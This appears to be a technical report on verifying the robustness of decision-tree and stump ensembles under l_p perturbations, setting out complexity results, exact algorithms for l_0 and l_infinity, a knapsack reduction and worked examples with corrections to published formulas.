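# Verifying the robustness of decision stump and tree ensembles under l_p perturbations: complexity and algorithms

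## The question, the models and the norms

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature after another against a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds an answer. A single tree is often a weak classifier, so practitioners combine dozens or hundreds of trees into an ensemble. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the best-known kinds of tree ensemble.

Like neural networks, these ensembles can change their answer when someone alters the input very slightly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, computed the smallest such alteration for several kinds of model on a handwritten-digit task. The tree ensembles had competitive accuracy but were consistently the most brittle. This is a practical problem in spam filtering, where senders have strong reason to look for such alterations. Robustness verification means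 proving, for one model and one input, that no change up to a stated size alters the predicted class. The difficulty of the proof depends on the kind of ensemble and on how one measures the size of a change.

### Trees, stumps and ensembles

An input x is a list of d numbers, one per feature. Each internal node of a tree holds a feature j and a threshold b, and sends the input to one child if x_j < b and to the other if x_j ≥ b. Each leaf holds a number, called its value. Since each node tests a single feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf are exactly those whose features each lie in their own interval. The product of these intervals is the leaf's box.

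A decision stump is the smallest such tree, with one test on one feature and two leaves. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

f(x) = w_l + w_r · 1[x_j ≥ b],

where the bracket equals 1 if the test holds and 0 if it does not. The stump's value is w_l below the threshold and w_l + w_r from the threshold upwards. Crude as this looks, the original AdaBoost algorithm used stumps, and so did early face detectors that ran in real time.

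An ensemble of T trees gives an input x the score F(x) = f_1(x) + … + f_T(x), where f_t(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree t. The ensemble predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Boosting builds this sum greedily, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Majority voting, a common rule for random forests, fits the same formula if every leaf has the value +1 or −1. The sign of the sum then gives the winner of the vote, and an odd number of trees rules out ties. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* that problems with more than two classes break down into several two-class problems, so two classes are enough for the theory.

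Authors differ on how to treat a value exactly on a threshold. Here, as in Andriushchenko and Hein, a rising value crosses a threshold when it reaches it. Calzavara and colleagues require the value to go past the threshold, so they have to add a tiny amount to the distance. The choice matters only when the allowed perturbation is exactly the size needed to reach one or more thresholds, which tends to happen in small worked examples.

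This report uses the following example throughout. An ensemble has three stumps, which test features A, B and C at thresholds of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The input is 0 on all three features, and the stumps output 4, 2 and 2, which gives a score of 8. Each stump outputs −3 when its feature is beyond the threshold.

| Feature | Change needed to cross the threshold | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 7 |
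| B | 0.4 | 5 |
| C | 0.4 | 5 |

No single crossing changes the class, because even crossing A leaves a score of 1. Any two crossings are enough to change it, because even B and C together bring the score to −2.

### Measuring a change

A perturbation δ adds an amount δ_j to each feature j. For any finite p above 0, its l_p size is

(|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

In the two limiting cases, the l_0 size is the number of features that change, and the l_infinity size is the largest change to any single feature. An l_p perturbation is one whose l_p size is at most some radius ε.

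For finite p above 0, raising both sides to the power p turns that condition into |δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p ≤ ε^p. The features share a budget of ε^p, so the more one feature uses, the less is left for the others. Under l_0 the features also share a budget, but every changed feature uses the same amount, however far it moves. Under l_infinity each feature may move by up to ε regardless of the others.

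The choice of measure depends on what one expects to go wrong with the input. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the smallest class-changing perturbation that each measure tends to produce. With l_0, it changes as few features as possible, by any amount, which suits an attacker who can rewrite only a handful of fields in a record. The l_1 size is the sum of absolute changes. It also favours changing few features, but takes into account how far each one moves. The l_2 size is Euclidean length and leads to small changes over more features. With l_infinity, the change spreads evenly across features, as it would if every sensor reading could be off by the same small amount.

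When p is between 0 and 1, the measure falls between counting the changed features (p = 0) and adding up the distances (p = 1). It penalises spreading a change across several features so heavily that it is not strictly a norm. With p = 1/2, changing one feature by 1 has size 1, but changing two features by 1 each has size 4, where a norm would allow at most 2. The complexity results below also cover these values of p.

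A change of 1 in one feature has size 1 under every p. Splitting it into changes of 0.5 in two features lowers the l_infinity size to 0.5 and the l_2 size to about 0.71, leaves the l_1 size at 1, and raises the sizes for p = 1/2 and for l_0 to 2.

All of this assumes that the features are on comparable scales, since a sum of changes in euros and changes in years means little. Andriushchenko and Hein rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues note that when features take only the values 0 and 1, l_1 and l_2 rank changes just as l_0 does, and the smallest class-changing perturbation under l_infinity always has size 1.

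### The decision question and the smallest perturbation

Given a model, an input x that it classifies correctly, a norm and a radius ε, the decision question is whether some perturbation δ of l_p size at most ε makes the model give x + δ a different class from x. If none does, the model is robust at x. Calzavara and colleagues call a prediction "stable" if no allowed perturbation changes it. Robustness also requires the prediction to be correct, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer is stable everywhere but useless.

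A closely related task is to find the size r* of the smallest perturbation that changes the class. In the running example, we can find r* by trying all combinations of crossings. Of the combinations that change the class, B with C needs the smallest perturbation under all four norms, so r* is 2 under l_0, 0.8 under l_1, about 0.57 under l_2 and 0.4 under l_infinity.

Knowing r* answers the decision question for every ε. Conversely, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that answering the decision question repeatedly, in a binary search over ε, locates r* to any desired precision. This works because a larger ε only adds perturbations, so the answer is "robust" for every radius below r* and "not robust" from r* onwards. In the example under l_1, crossing all three thresholds takes a perturbation of size 1.3, so r* lies between 0 and 1.3.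 At ε = 0.65 a perturbation can cross only one threshold at a time, and the answer is "robust". At 0.975 it can cross B and C together, and the answer is "not robust"; the same holds at 0.8125. These three questions narrow the range to between 0.65 and 0.8125, and ten would leave an interval about 0.001 wide. Under l_0 the search finds r* exactly, because r* is a whole number no larger than d. For an image of 784 pixels this takes about ten questions. The two tasks are therefore about equally hard, and results on one carry over to the other.

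### Attacks, sound verifiers and complete verifiers

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the class. If it finds one, the model is not robust at that input, and the size of the perturbation is an upper bound on r*. Failure to find one does not prove that the model is robust.

The running example shows how easily an attack can fail. Suppose the l_1 budget is 0.8, and the attack always picks the threshold with the largest fall in score per unit of change. It crosses A first, because the score falls by 14 per unit there, against 12.5 for B and C. It then has 0.3 left, too little to cross either of the others, and stops at a score of 1. Crossing B and C instead would use exactly 0.8 and change the class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, recall that many defences that had looked strong against known attacks failed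 as soon as somebody wrote a better attack.

A sound verifier returns "robust" only when the model is robust at the given input and radius, so that answer is a certificate. It may also fail to decide. A verifier that never decides is still sound, so the usefulness of a sound verifier depends on how often it decides. The largest radius it certifies is a lower bound on r*. A complete verifier is sound and also returns "robust" whenever that is true, so it decides every case.

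A sound but incomplete method can fail to certify a robust input, as in a three-tree example from Calzavara and colleagues. The trees decide by majority vote, the first feature of the input has the value 11, and the attacker may change it by at most 2. Lowering the feature can make the first tree vote wrongly, raising it can make the second tree vote wrongly, and no allowed change affects the third tree's vote. A verifier that takes the worst case of each tree separately counts two wrong votes out of three and cannot certify the input. But the ensemble is robust on this input, because no perturbation can lower and raise the same feature at once. The separate worst cases are quick to compute, but they ignore which of them can happen together.

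The share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or that an attack successfully perturbs is a lower bound on the true error under perturbation. The verified error, which is the share that the model misclassifies or that the verifier does not show to be robust, is an upper bound. The upper bound is exact if the verifier is complete.

### What an l_infinity certificate covers

Certificates sometimes carry over from one norm to another. Let p be at least 1, and let m be the largest absolute change in δ. One of the terms |δ_j|^p equals m^p and the others are not negative, so

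m^p ≤ |δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p.

The l_infinity size of a perturbation δ is at most its l_p size, because the largest |δ_i|^p is at most the sum of |δ_i|^p over all features. Every perturbation within l_p radius ε is therefore also within l_infinity radius ε, so a certificate for l_infinity at radius ε also holds for l_p at radius ε. The same argument works for p between 0 and 1, but not for l_0, where a single feature may change by any amount.

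Separate work on finite p is still needed because an l_infinity certificate of radius ε guarantees robustness in other norms only up to the same radius ε. In the running example, l_infinity certificates exist for every radius below 0.4, so they cover l_1 perturbations below 0.4, but the model withstands all l_1 perturbations below 0.8. This gap grows in high dimensions. Changing all 784 pixels of an image by ε has l_infinity size ε but l_2 size 28ε and l_1 size 784ε, so people who study l_1 or l_2 usually choose much larger radii. Wang and colleagues test stump ensembles on the MNIST handwritten digits against l_1 perturbations of size 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l_infinity certificate of radius 1 would cover every possible image, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer could have one. The difference in radii also explains how a model with good l_infinity certificates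 can still be vulnerable in other norms, which Wang and colleagues report from earlier work on neural networks.

### What "NP-complete" means here

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows, in the worst case, with the length of the input. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in that length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. This kind of certificate is different from a verifier's certificate of robustness. For the question "does a class-changing perturbation exist?", the natural certificate is the perturbation itself, which a computer can check by measuring its size, running the changed input through the trees, and looking at the sign of the score.

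A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time algorithm that converts any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a polynomial-time algorithm for Y would also give one for X. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. In the early 1970s, Cook and Levin independently found the first natural example, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. Another problem can now be proved hard by reducing any known NP-complete problem to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives several chains of such reductions. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them, so none exists unless P = NP, which few researchers expect.

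Wang and colleagues phrase their question so that "yes" means robust, and then call it NP-complete. Strictly, the NP-complete question is the opposite one, whether a class-changing perturbation exists. Robustness is a claim about all allowed perturbations and has no obvious short certificate, so the question of whether a model is robust belongs to coNP, the class of complements of NP problems. The distinction hardly matters for running times, since an algorithm that decides one question decides the other by swapping the answers.

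Some NP-complete problems can be practical to solve when their numbers are small or coarsely rounded. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to decide whether some selection stays within a weight limit and reaches a target value. When the weights are whole numbers, a table with one row per item and one column per possible weight solves it. The work grows with the weight limit, but the input contains only the limit's digits, so each extra decimal digit makes the table about ten times wider. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but exponential in the number of digits needed to write them.

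NP-completeness is also a worst-case result. Kantchelian and colleagues proved it for tree ensembles, but noted that models from ordinary training may still be easy to handle in practice.

### How hard each case is

For a single tree the decision question is easy, since one can visit every leaf and measure the distance to its box. Chen and colleagues gave an algorithm for l_infinity that does constant work per node. Wang and colleagues extended the approach to every p, in time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. Calzavara and colleagues combined the two to get constant work per node for l_0 and whole-number p as well.

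Stump ensembles are unusual because verifying them takes polynomial time for l_0 and l_infinity but is NP-hard for every finite p above 0. Andriushchenko and Hein gave the l_infinity algorithm. Wang and colleagues gave the l_0 algorithm and proved hardness for finite p by a reduction from knapsack. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) contains a separate hardness proof for whole-number p from 1 upwards. Both proofs need only ensembles in which each stump uses a different feature.

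Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the choice of norm no longer makes the problem easier once the trees may be deeper, since their argument does not depend on the distance. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) find the same divide between easy and hard cases while studying explanations. They ask how few yes-or-no features must change to alter a prediction, which is the l_0 question. This problem can be solved in polynomial time for one tree but is NP-complete for tree ensembles, under both majority and weighted voting.

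In the table, T is the number of stumps and d the number of features.

| Model | l_0 | l_p, finite p above 0 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Stump ensemble | polynomial, O(T + d log d) | NP-complete | polynomial, O(T log T) |
| Tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

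## Cases with exact polynomial algorithms: one tree in any norm, stumps under l_0 and l_infinity

Each input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, so a perturbation can change a single tree's prediction only by moving the input into the box of a leaf whose value has the opposite sign. The size of the smallest such perturbation is the distance from the input to the nearest of these boxes. Verifying a single tree is sometimes useful in itself. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that verified one tree to assess a reinforcement-learning policy.

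### Building the boxes of a tree

At the root, every feature can take any value, so each interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. A node that tests feature j at threshold b changes only the interval of feature j. If that interval is [l_j, r_j) on arrival, the left child gets [l_j, min(r_j, b)) and the right child gets [max(l_j, b), r_j). The intervals include the lower end and exclude the upper one because a value exactly on a threshold goes right. Chen and colleagues send such a value left, so their intervals exclude the lower end and include the upper one.

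Repeating this step down to the leaves gives each leaf its box. If l_j ≥ r_j, no input reaches that child, so the verifier skips the whole branch.

### The nearest point of a box

Take an input x and the box of some leaf. For each feature, the gap is the distance from x_j to the interval:

- l_j − x_j if x_j lies below the interval,
- 0 if x_j lies inside it,
- x_j − r_j if x_j lies at or beyond the upper end.

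The nearest point z matches x in every feature where x is already inside the box's interval and takes the nearer end of the interval in every other feature. Wang and colleagues prove that z is the nearest point for every p from 0 to infinity. A box restricts each feature separately, so z can have the smallest possible change in every feature at once. Making any of these changes larger never reduces the l_p size, so no other point in the box is closer to x. The value of p affects only how the changes are combined into a distance.

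This would fail for a region with a slanted edge. If the target were all points with x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1 and the input were (0, 0), the nearest point under l_2 would be (0.5, 0.5), but under l_0 changing one feature by 1 would be better. Trees don't have this problem because each node tests a single feature.

An example tree first tests whether feature 1 is below 0.6. If it is, the tree tests feature 2 at 0.7, and otherwise at 0.5. The input (0.3, 0.1) reaches leaf A.

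| Leaf | Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Gaps | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | below 0.6 | below 0.7 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | negative | below 0.6 | 0.7 or more | 0 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | positive | 0.6 or more | below 0.5 | 0.3 and 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | negative | 0.6 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Leaf C is the closest of the other leaves in all three norms, but it has the same class as A, so reaching it does not change the prediction. Each leaf has the same nearest point in every norm, but the closer of the two negative leaves is B under l_1 and D under l_2 and l_infinity. The smallest class-changing perturbation r* is therefore 0.6 under l_1, 0.5 under l_2 and 0.4 under l_infinity. Under l_0 it is 1, because reaching B requires changing only one feature.

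### From O(dn) to O(n)

Computing the gap for every leaf and feature takes O(dn) steps for n leaves and d features. Much of this work is unnecessary. For example, a full tree of depth 6 on 784-pixel images has 64 leaves, so the direct method computes about 50,000 gaps, even though each path from root to leaf tests at most six pixels.

Chen and colleagues remove the factor d for l_infinity by computing the distance while walking down the tree. The algorithm visits the nodes depth-first and tracks the largest gap so far. Each step shrinks only one interval, so the algorithm computes the new gap for that interval and keeps the larger of it and the previous largest gap. When it returns from a branch, it restores the old interval. In the example, entering the right half of the tree gives a distance of 0.3, and going on to leaf D raises it to 0.4. The work per node is constant, and a binary tree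 with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so the total is O(n).

The published listing has two errors that an implementation should correct. It initializes the minimum distance to 0 instead of infinity, so no later distance can replace it. It also accepts intervals with equal endpoints, but a half-open interval with equal endpoints is empty.

For finite p above 0, the verifier can keep a running sum of each feature's gap raised to the power p. When a node tests a feature already tested on the path, the verifier replaces that feature's old term with the new one. For leaf D under l_2, the sum goes from 0.09 to 0.25, whose square root is the 0.5 in the table. For l_0, the verifier counts the features outside their intervals. For l_infinity, it does not need to replace the old term, because a feature's gap never shrinks on the way down.

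Since the distance never decreases on the way down the tree, a verifier with a fixed radius ε can also abandon a branch as soon as the distance exceeds ε. With ε = 0.2, it would reach only leaf A in the example. The smallest value among the remaining leaves is the lowest the tree can output within the radius, which is useful later for bounding whole ensembles.

### Values exactly on a threshold

A rising feature enters an interval when it reaches the lower end, but a falling feature has to go below the upper end, because that end is excluded. Suppose the input to the same tree is (0.9, 0.8), which reaches the negative leaf D. The gap to the positive leaf C is 0.3, all of it in feature 2. An l_infinity perturbation of size 0.3 can lower feature 2 to exactly 0.5, which still belongs to D. Reaching leaf A also takes more than 0.3, because feature 1 would have to fall below 0.6. Any radius above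 0.3 is enough to change the class, so r* is 0.3, but the model is still robust at a radius of exactly r*.

For finite p above 0, a single falling feature makes the distance to a box unattainable, because the feature must move slightly more than its gap, which raises the total. Under l_infinity, the distance is unattainable only if a falling feature has the largest gap, because one with a smaller gap can move slightly further without raising the maximum.

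Wang and colleagues treat a leaf's box as reachable whenever its distance from the input is at most ε. If the distance is exactly ε but no point in the box is that close, this rule counts a leaf that no allowed perturbation can reach. The verifier may then answer "not robust" for a robust input, but it never makes the opposite mistake, so it remains sound.

Under l_0, an extra step past a threshold adds nothing to the distance, so some perturbation always attains it. However, features that start exactly on a threshold can be miscounted. From the input (0.9, 0.5), for example, any decrease in feature 2 leads to leaf C. The gap is 0, but one feature has to change, so the l_0 distance is 1. Wang and colleagues' published nearest-point formula leaves such a feature unchanged and doesn't count it. An exact l_0 verifier should count every feature that lies outside its half-open interval, including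 those with a gap of 0. This matters most for whole-number data, where values may often coincide with thresholds.

### Splitting a stump ensemble by feature

Checking every leaf does not work directly for an ensemble, because T stumps offer up to 2^T combinations of leaves. But a stump depends on only one feature, so the stumps can be grouped by the feature they test. The score then becomes

F(x) = g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d),

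where g_j(x_j) is the sum of the outputs of all stumps that test feature j. If no stump tests a feature, its term is 0.

Each g_j is a step function. Suppose m stumps test feature j, at thresholds b_1 ≤ b_2 ≤ … ≤ b_m. Let L_s be the value of the left leaf of stump s and R_s the value of its right leaf. If x_j is at least b_t and below b_(t+1), it has crossed the first t thresholds and none of the others. The first t stumps therefore output their right values, and the remaining stumps output their left values:

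v_t = R_1 + … + R_t + L_(t+1) + … + L_m.

Here t runs from 0 (below all thresholds) to m (above all of them). The verifier computes v_0 as the sum of the left values and each later value as v_t = v_(t−1) + R_t − L_t, so one pass over the sorted stumps gives all m + 1 values.

Wang and colleagues' formula swaps the left and right values, using left values for the first t stumps and right values for the rest. This contradicts their definition of a stump, which outputs its left value below the threshold. For example, stump A of the running example outputs 4 below 0.5 and −3 from 0.5 upwards, so v_1 must be −3, but the printed formula gives 4. Their intervals also exclude the lower threshold and include the upper one, although their stumps send a value equal to the threshold to the right.

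With several stumps on one feature, the interchange can cause a verifier to miss a successful perturbation. Suppose one stump outputs 1 below 0.3 and −1 from 0.3 on, and another outputs −1 below 0.6 and 1 from 0.6 on. Their sum is 0 below 0.3, −2 between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0 beyond 0.6. The interchanged formula gives +2 in the middle interval, so a verifier that used it would miss the drop to −2. The error affects only the formula for the interval values, and the algorithms that use those values are correct once the values are corrected.

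### Stumps under l_infinity

Because the features share no budget under l_infinity, Andriushchenko and Hein can split the search for the lowest score into one small search per feature:

min F(x + δ) = min g_1(x_1 + δ_1) + … + min g_d(x_d + δ_d),

where every δ_j lies between −ε and ε. The score cannot fall below the right-hand side, because no feature can contribute less than its own minimum. The score also reaches that value, because one perturbation can make the best move in every feature at once and still have l_infinity size at most ε. With a shared budget, as for finite p above 0, these moves together could cost too much.

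If the input belongs to the negative class, the verifier first reverses the signs of all leaf values. The model is then robust if and only if the lowest score is strictly above 0.

The search within one feature goes as follows:

1. Collect the stumps that test the feature, and merge those with equal thresholds by adding their jumps R_s − L_s.
2. Keep the thresholds b with x_j − ε < b ≤ x_j + ε, and sort them.
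3. Start at x_j − ε with a running sum of 0, add the jump at each threshold in turn, and remember where the sum was lowest.
4. Evaluate g_j at that point and add the result to the total.

The two inequality signs in step 2 handle ties. A perturbation of at most ε can move the feature across a threshold at x_j + ε, because the feature only has to equal it, but not across one at x_j − ε, because the feature would have to go below it.

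Merging equal thresholds is necessary for soundness. Suppose one stump lowers the score by 3 at 0.2, and two stumps at 0.4 change it by −5 and +8. Without merging, the running sum would go from −3 to −8 and then to 0. The algorithm would record 0.4 as the best point, although the actual change there is 0, and would miss the drop of 3 between 0.2 and 0.4. It could then report that an input is robust when it is not.

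In the running example, no threshold is within reach at ε = 0.3, so the score stays at 8 and the model is robust. At ε = 0.4, a perturbation can cross the thresholds of B and C together. Each crossing lowers the score by 5, so the score falls to −2 and the model is not robust. The algorithm picks a change of 0.4 for each of B and C and −0.4 for A, and together these changes form a perturbation that proves the model is not robust. It picks −0.4 for A because it starts its search at the lower end of the range and finds no lower output further up. This change crosses no threshold, so A's stump still outputs 4.

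Checking only the two ends of a feature's range can miss the minimum. For the pair of stumps above, with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6, an input value of 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the output is 0 at the input and at both ends of the range, and −2 only between the thresholds. Andriushchenko and Hein's cube attack either moves a feature to one end of its range or leaves it unchanged, so it would miss this drop. They consider such cases unlikely at small radii.

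Sorting the thresholds takes O(T log T) steps, and the rest of the work is proportional to T and d. The thresholds are part of the model, so a verifier can sort them once and reuse the order for every input.

Finding the smallest class-changing perturbation requires checking at most T + 1 values of ε, because the lowest score can change only when another threshold comes within reach. Andriushchenko and Hein try these radii in ascending order until the class changes, which takes O(T² log T) steps. The lowest score never rises as ε grows, so a binary search through the sorted radii would need only about ten checks for 1,000 stumps. In the running example, the radii are 0, 0.4 and 0.5, with lowest scores of 8, −2 and −9, so r* is 0.4. For a threshold below the input, the radius must exceed the distance by a tiny amount. The published listing subtracts this amount instead of adding it, which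 makes the radius slightly too small.

The result stays exact if each feature has its own radius, which is useful when some measurements are less reliable than others. With radii of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B and C, the running example is robust, because only A can cross its threshold and the score stays at 1. Chen and colleagues note that the same holds for trees, where any box of allowed inputs can replace the l_infinity ball.

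The second extension covers models with K classes, which have one ensemble per class and predict the class with the highest score. Andriushchenko and Hein subtract the ensemble of another class from that of the correct class. With T stumps per class, the difference is an ensemble of 2T stumps. If the lowest score of this difference over the allowed perturbations is above 0, none of them can change the prediction to the other class. Repeating this for all K − 1 other classes determines whether the prediction is robust.

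How much does the exact calculation gain over a cruder bound that takes the worst reachable leaf of every stump separately? Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) report both for ordinarily trained stumps on eight datasets. The two figures agree on the five image datasets. On the other three, the crude bound overstates the error under perturbation:

| Dataset | ε | Exact error | Crude bound |
|---|---|---|---|
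| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 98.5% | 100% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 42.8% | 44.9% |

The bounds can differ only if several stumps test the same feature, because otherwise the stumps' worst cases never conflict. Stumps are more likely to share a feature when there are few features. The breast-cancer and diabetes datasets have 10 and 8 features, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

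### Stumps under l_0

Under l_0 the perturbation may change at most k features, but each of them may take any value. The largest possible fall from changing feature j is therefore

D_j = g_j(x_j) − (the lowest of v_0, …, v_m).

D_j is never negative, since leaving a feature unchanged is always allowed. Wang and colleagues compute D_j for every feature, sort the results and add up the k largest. The lowest score under an l_0 perturbation of at most k features is F(x) minus that sum.

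An exchange argument shows that no other choice does better. Suppose a set of k features omits a, one of the k features with the largest falls. The set must then contain some feature b that is not one of those k. Since D_a is at least D_b, replacing b with a cannot reduce the total fall. Repeating this exchange turns the set into the k features with the largest falls without ever reducing the total. If a set has fewer than k features, adding more cannot reduce the total either.

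The exchange is possible because changing any feature uses the same amount of the budget. Under l_1, replacing B with A in the running example would increase the fall but also use more of the budget, so the new set might exceed it.

In the running example, the score is 8 and the falls are 7, 5 and 5. Changing one feature can lower the score only to 8 − 7 = 1, so the model is robust for k = 1, but changing two can lower it to 8 − 7 − 5 = −4, so the model is not robust for k = 2. The verifier sorts the falls once and can then check every k. The value of r* is the number of falls it must subtract, largest first, before the score is no longer positive.

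If each feature's thresholds are already sorted, the running time is O(T + d log d), with O(T) for the interval values and O(d log d) for sorting the d falls.

The same numbers measure how much each feature matters for a given input. Chen and colleagues call a feature unimportant if no change to it alone can alter the prediction. In a stump ensemble, feature j is unimportant when D_j is smaller than the score. Changing several unimportant features together can still alter the prediction. In the running example, all three features are unimportant, yet changing any two of them can change the class.

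### How stump ensembles fare when one feature changes

Wang and colleagues applied the l_0 algorithm to ensembles of 20 stumps on five datasets. They trained the ensembles with Andriushchenko and Hein's method for robustness against l_infinity rather than l_0 perturbations. The table shows the verified error when one feature may change, and the average number of features that could change without altering the prediction. The error on unchanged inputs is the figure Wang and colleagues report for 20-stump models trained the same way.

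| Dataset | Features | Error on unchanged inputs | Verified error, one changed feature | Average number of harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 784 | 1.68% | 4.50% | 3.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 784 | 7.50% | 16.35% | 2.09 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 784 | 4.52% | 26.43% | 1.22 |
| breast-cancer | 10 | 4.37% | 95.62% | 0.04 |
| diabetes | 8 | 29.2% | 100% | 0 |

These verified errors are exact because the algorithm is complete. On the diabetes data, every correctly classified test input has some single feature whose change alters the prediction. The check took about half a millisecond per input on the two small datasets and 10 to 12 milliseconds on the images, in Python on an Intel Core i5 processor.

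On the breast-cancer dataset, Wang and colleagues report a verified error of only 10.94% under l_infinity perturbations of size 0.3, for a model of the same size trained the same way. Training against small changes in all features at once evidently did little to protect these models against a large change in one feature.

The number of features probably explains much of the difference between the datasets. If 20 stumps share 8 features, at least one feature is used by three or more stumps, and changing that feature may flip the outputs of all of them. On images, each stump can test a different pixel, so changing one pixel may affect only one stump in 20. Even so, about a fifth of the MNIST 2 vs. 6 test images are classified correctly but can be flipped by changing one pixel.

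The model may still be useful despite the 100% on the diabetes data. An l_0 perturbation can replace one of a patient's eight measurements with any value. Such a change can reflect a real difference in the patient's condition, and a good classifier may have to respond to it. The one-feature test is more reasonable for images, where a single pixel should rarely decide what the picture shows.

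## Why stump ensembles are NP-complete for finite p above 0

The exact algorithms for l_infinity and l_0 find how far each feature alone can lower the score, then add up all the reductions for l_infinity or the k largest for l_0. Treating features separately no longer works for finite p above 0, because the features share a budget and use different amounts of it. An attacker with an l_1 budget of 0.8 who moves feature A by 0.5 has only 0.3 left for the other features. Wang and colleagues call this a correlation between the perturbations of different features. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) gives this correlation as the reason methods built for l_infinity do not carry over to other norms.

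### Choosing which thresholds to cross

In the running example, crossing a threshold at distance a uses a^p of the budget. These are all the sets of thresholds that an attacker can cross:

| Thresholds crossed | Score | Cost under l_1 | Cost under l_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | 3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B and C | −2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| A and one of B, C | −4 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| All three | −9 | 1.3 | 0.57 |

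The set of B and C changes the class with the smallest perturbation, so r* is 0.8 under l_1 and √0.32, or about 0.566, under l_2, as before. With T stumps on separate features, the table would have up to 2^T rows, so a verifier needs a better method than listing them.

Treating the features separately is fast but gives a loose bound. At an l_1 radius of 0.5, a perturbation can cross any one of the three thresholds, but only one at a time. Adding up the score drops from all three gives a score of −9, while the true minimum is 1.

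The greedy attack described earlier, which picks the largest fall in score per unit of budget used, errs in the other direction. With an l_1 budget of 0.8, it crosses A and gets stuck at a score of 1. Under l_2 the same rule happens to work, because the fall per unit of budget is 28 for A and 31.25 for B and C. But if crossing A lowered the score by 7.9 instead of 7, the attack would cross A first under l_2 as well and stop at a score of 0.1.

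The greedy attack can also fall much further short of the best attack. Suppose crossing a threshold at distance 0.01 lowers the score by 1, and crossing a threshold on another feature at distance 1 lowers it by 50. With an l_1 budget of 1, the greedy attack crosses the near threshold first, because that lowers the score by 100 per unit of distance, compared with 50 for the far one. The remaining budget of 0.99 is too small to cross the far threshold, so the attack lowers the score by only 1 when 50 was possible.

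Greedy choice fails because moving only part of the way to a threshold leaves the score unchanged. If moving three quarters of the way produced three quarters of the fall, the greedy order would be optimal. In the running example, the 0.3 left after crossing A would then lower the score by another 3.75, for a total fall of 10.75. No real perturbation can lower the score by more than this, so the total is a sound bound on the fall when each stump has its own feature. Bounding the fall this way certifies the running example for every l_1 radius below 0.58. Treating the features separately certifies it only below 0.4, and the model is actually robust below 0.8.

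### The reduction from knapsack

When each stump has its own feature, the attacker's problem has the form of a knapsack problem. Each item is a threshold the attacker can cross. Its weight is the pth power of the distance to the threshold, and its value is the resulting fall in the score. The attacker wants a set of crossings whose total weight is at most ε^p and that lowers the score far enough. To prove hardness, one must show the converse, that every knapsack problem can be written as a robustness problem for stumps.

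Wang and colleagues start from T items, where item i has weight w_i and value v_i, and ask whether some set of items weighs at most C and is worth at least D. They take an input x with T features and give each feature one stump:

g_i(s) = D/T − v_i · 1[s > x_i + w_i^(1/p)].

The radius is ε = C^(1/p). The threshold of stump i lies at distance w_i^(1/p), so crossing it adds w_i to the p-th power of the perturbation's l_p norm, which can be at most ε^p = C. The score starts at D because each of the T stumps contributes D/T. Crossing the thresholds in a set S lowers the score to D minus the total value of S.

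Suppose some allowed perturbation brings the score below 0, and let S be the set of items whose thresholds it crosses. The limit on perturbation size ensures that the weights in S add up to at most C, and the values in S must add up to at least D, so S solves the knapsack problem. Conversely, if a set S solves the knapsack problem, the attacker can move each feature in S to its threshold and leave the others unchanged. This perturbation is within the allowed limit and, according to the proof, brings the score below 0.

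The running example under l_1 gives a knapsack problem once its costs are multiplied by 10. The items weigh 5, 4 and 4 and are worth 7, 5 and 5, and both the weight limit and the target are 8. The construction turns this problem into a different ensemble for each p:

| | Weight | Value | Distance, p = 1/2 | Distance, p = 1 | Distance, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 25 | 5 | 2.236… |
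| B | 4 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Radius | 8 | | 64 | 8 | 2.828… |

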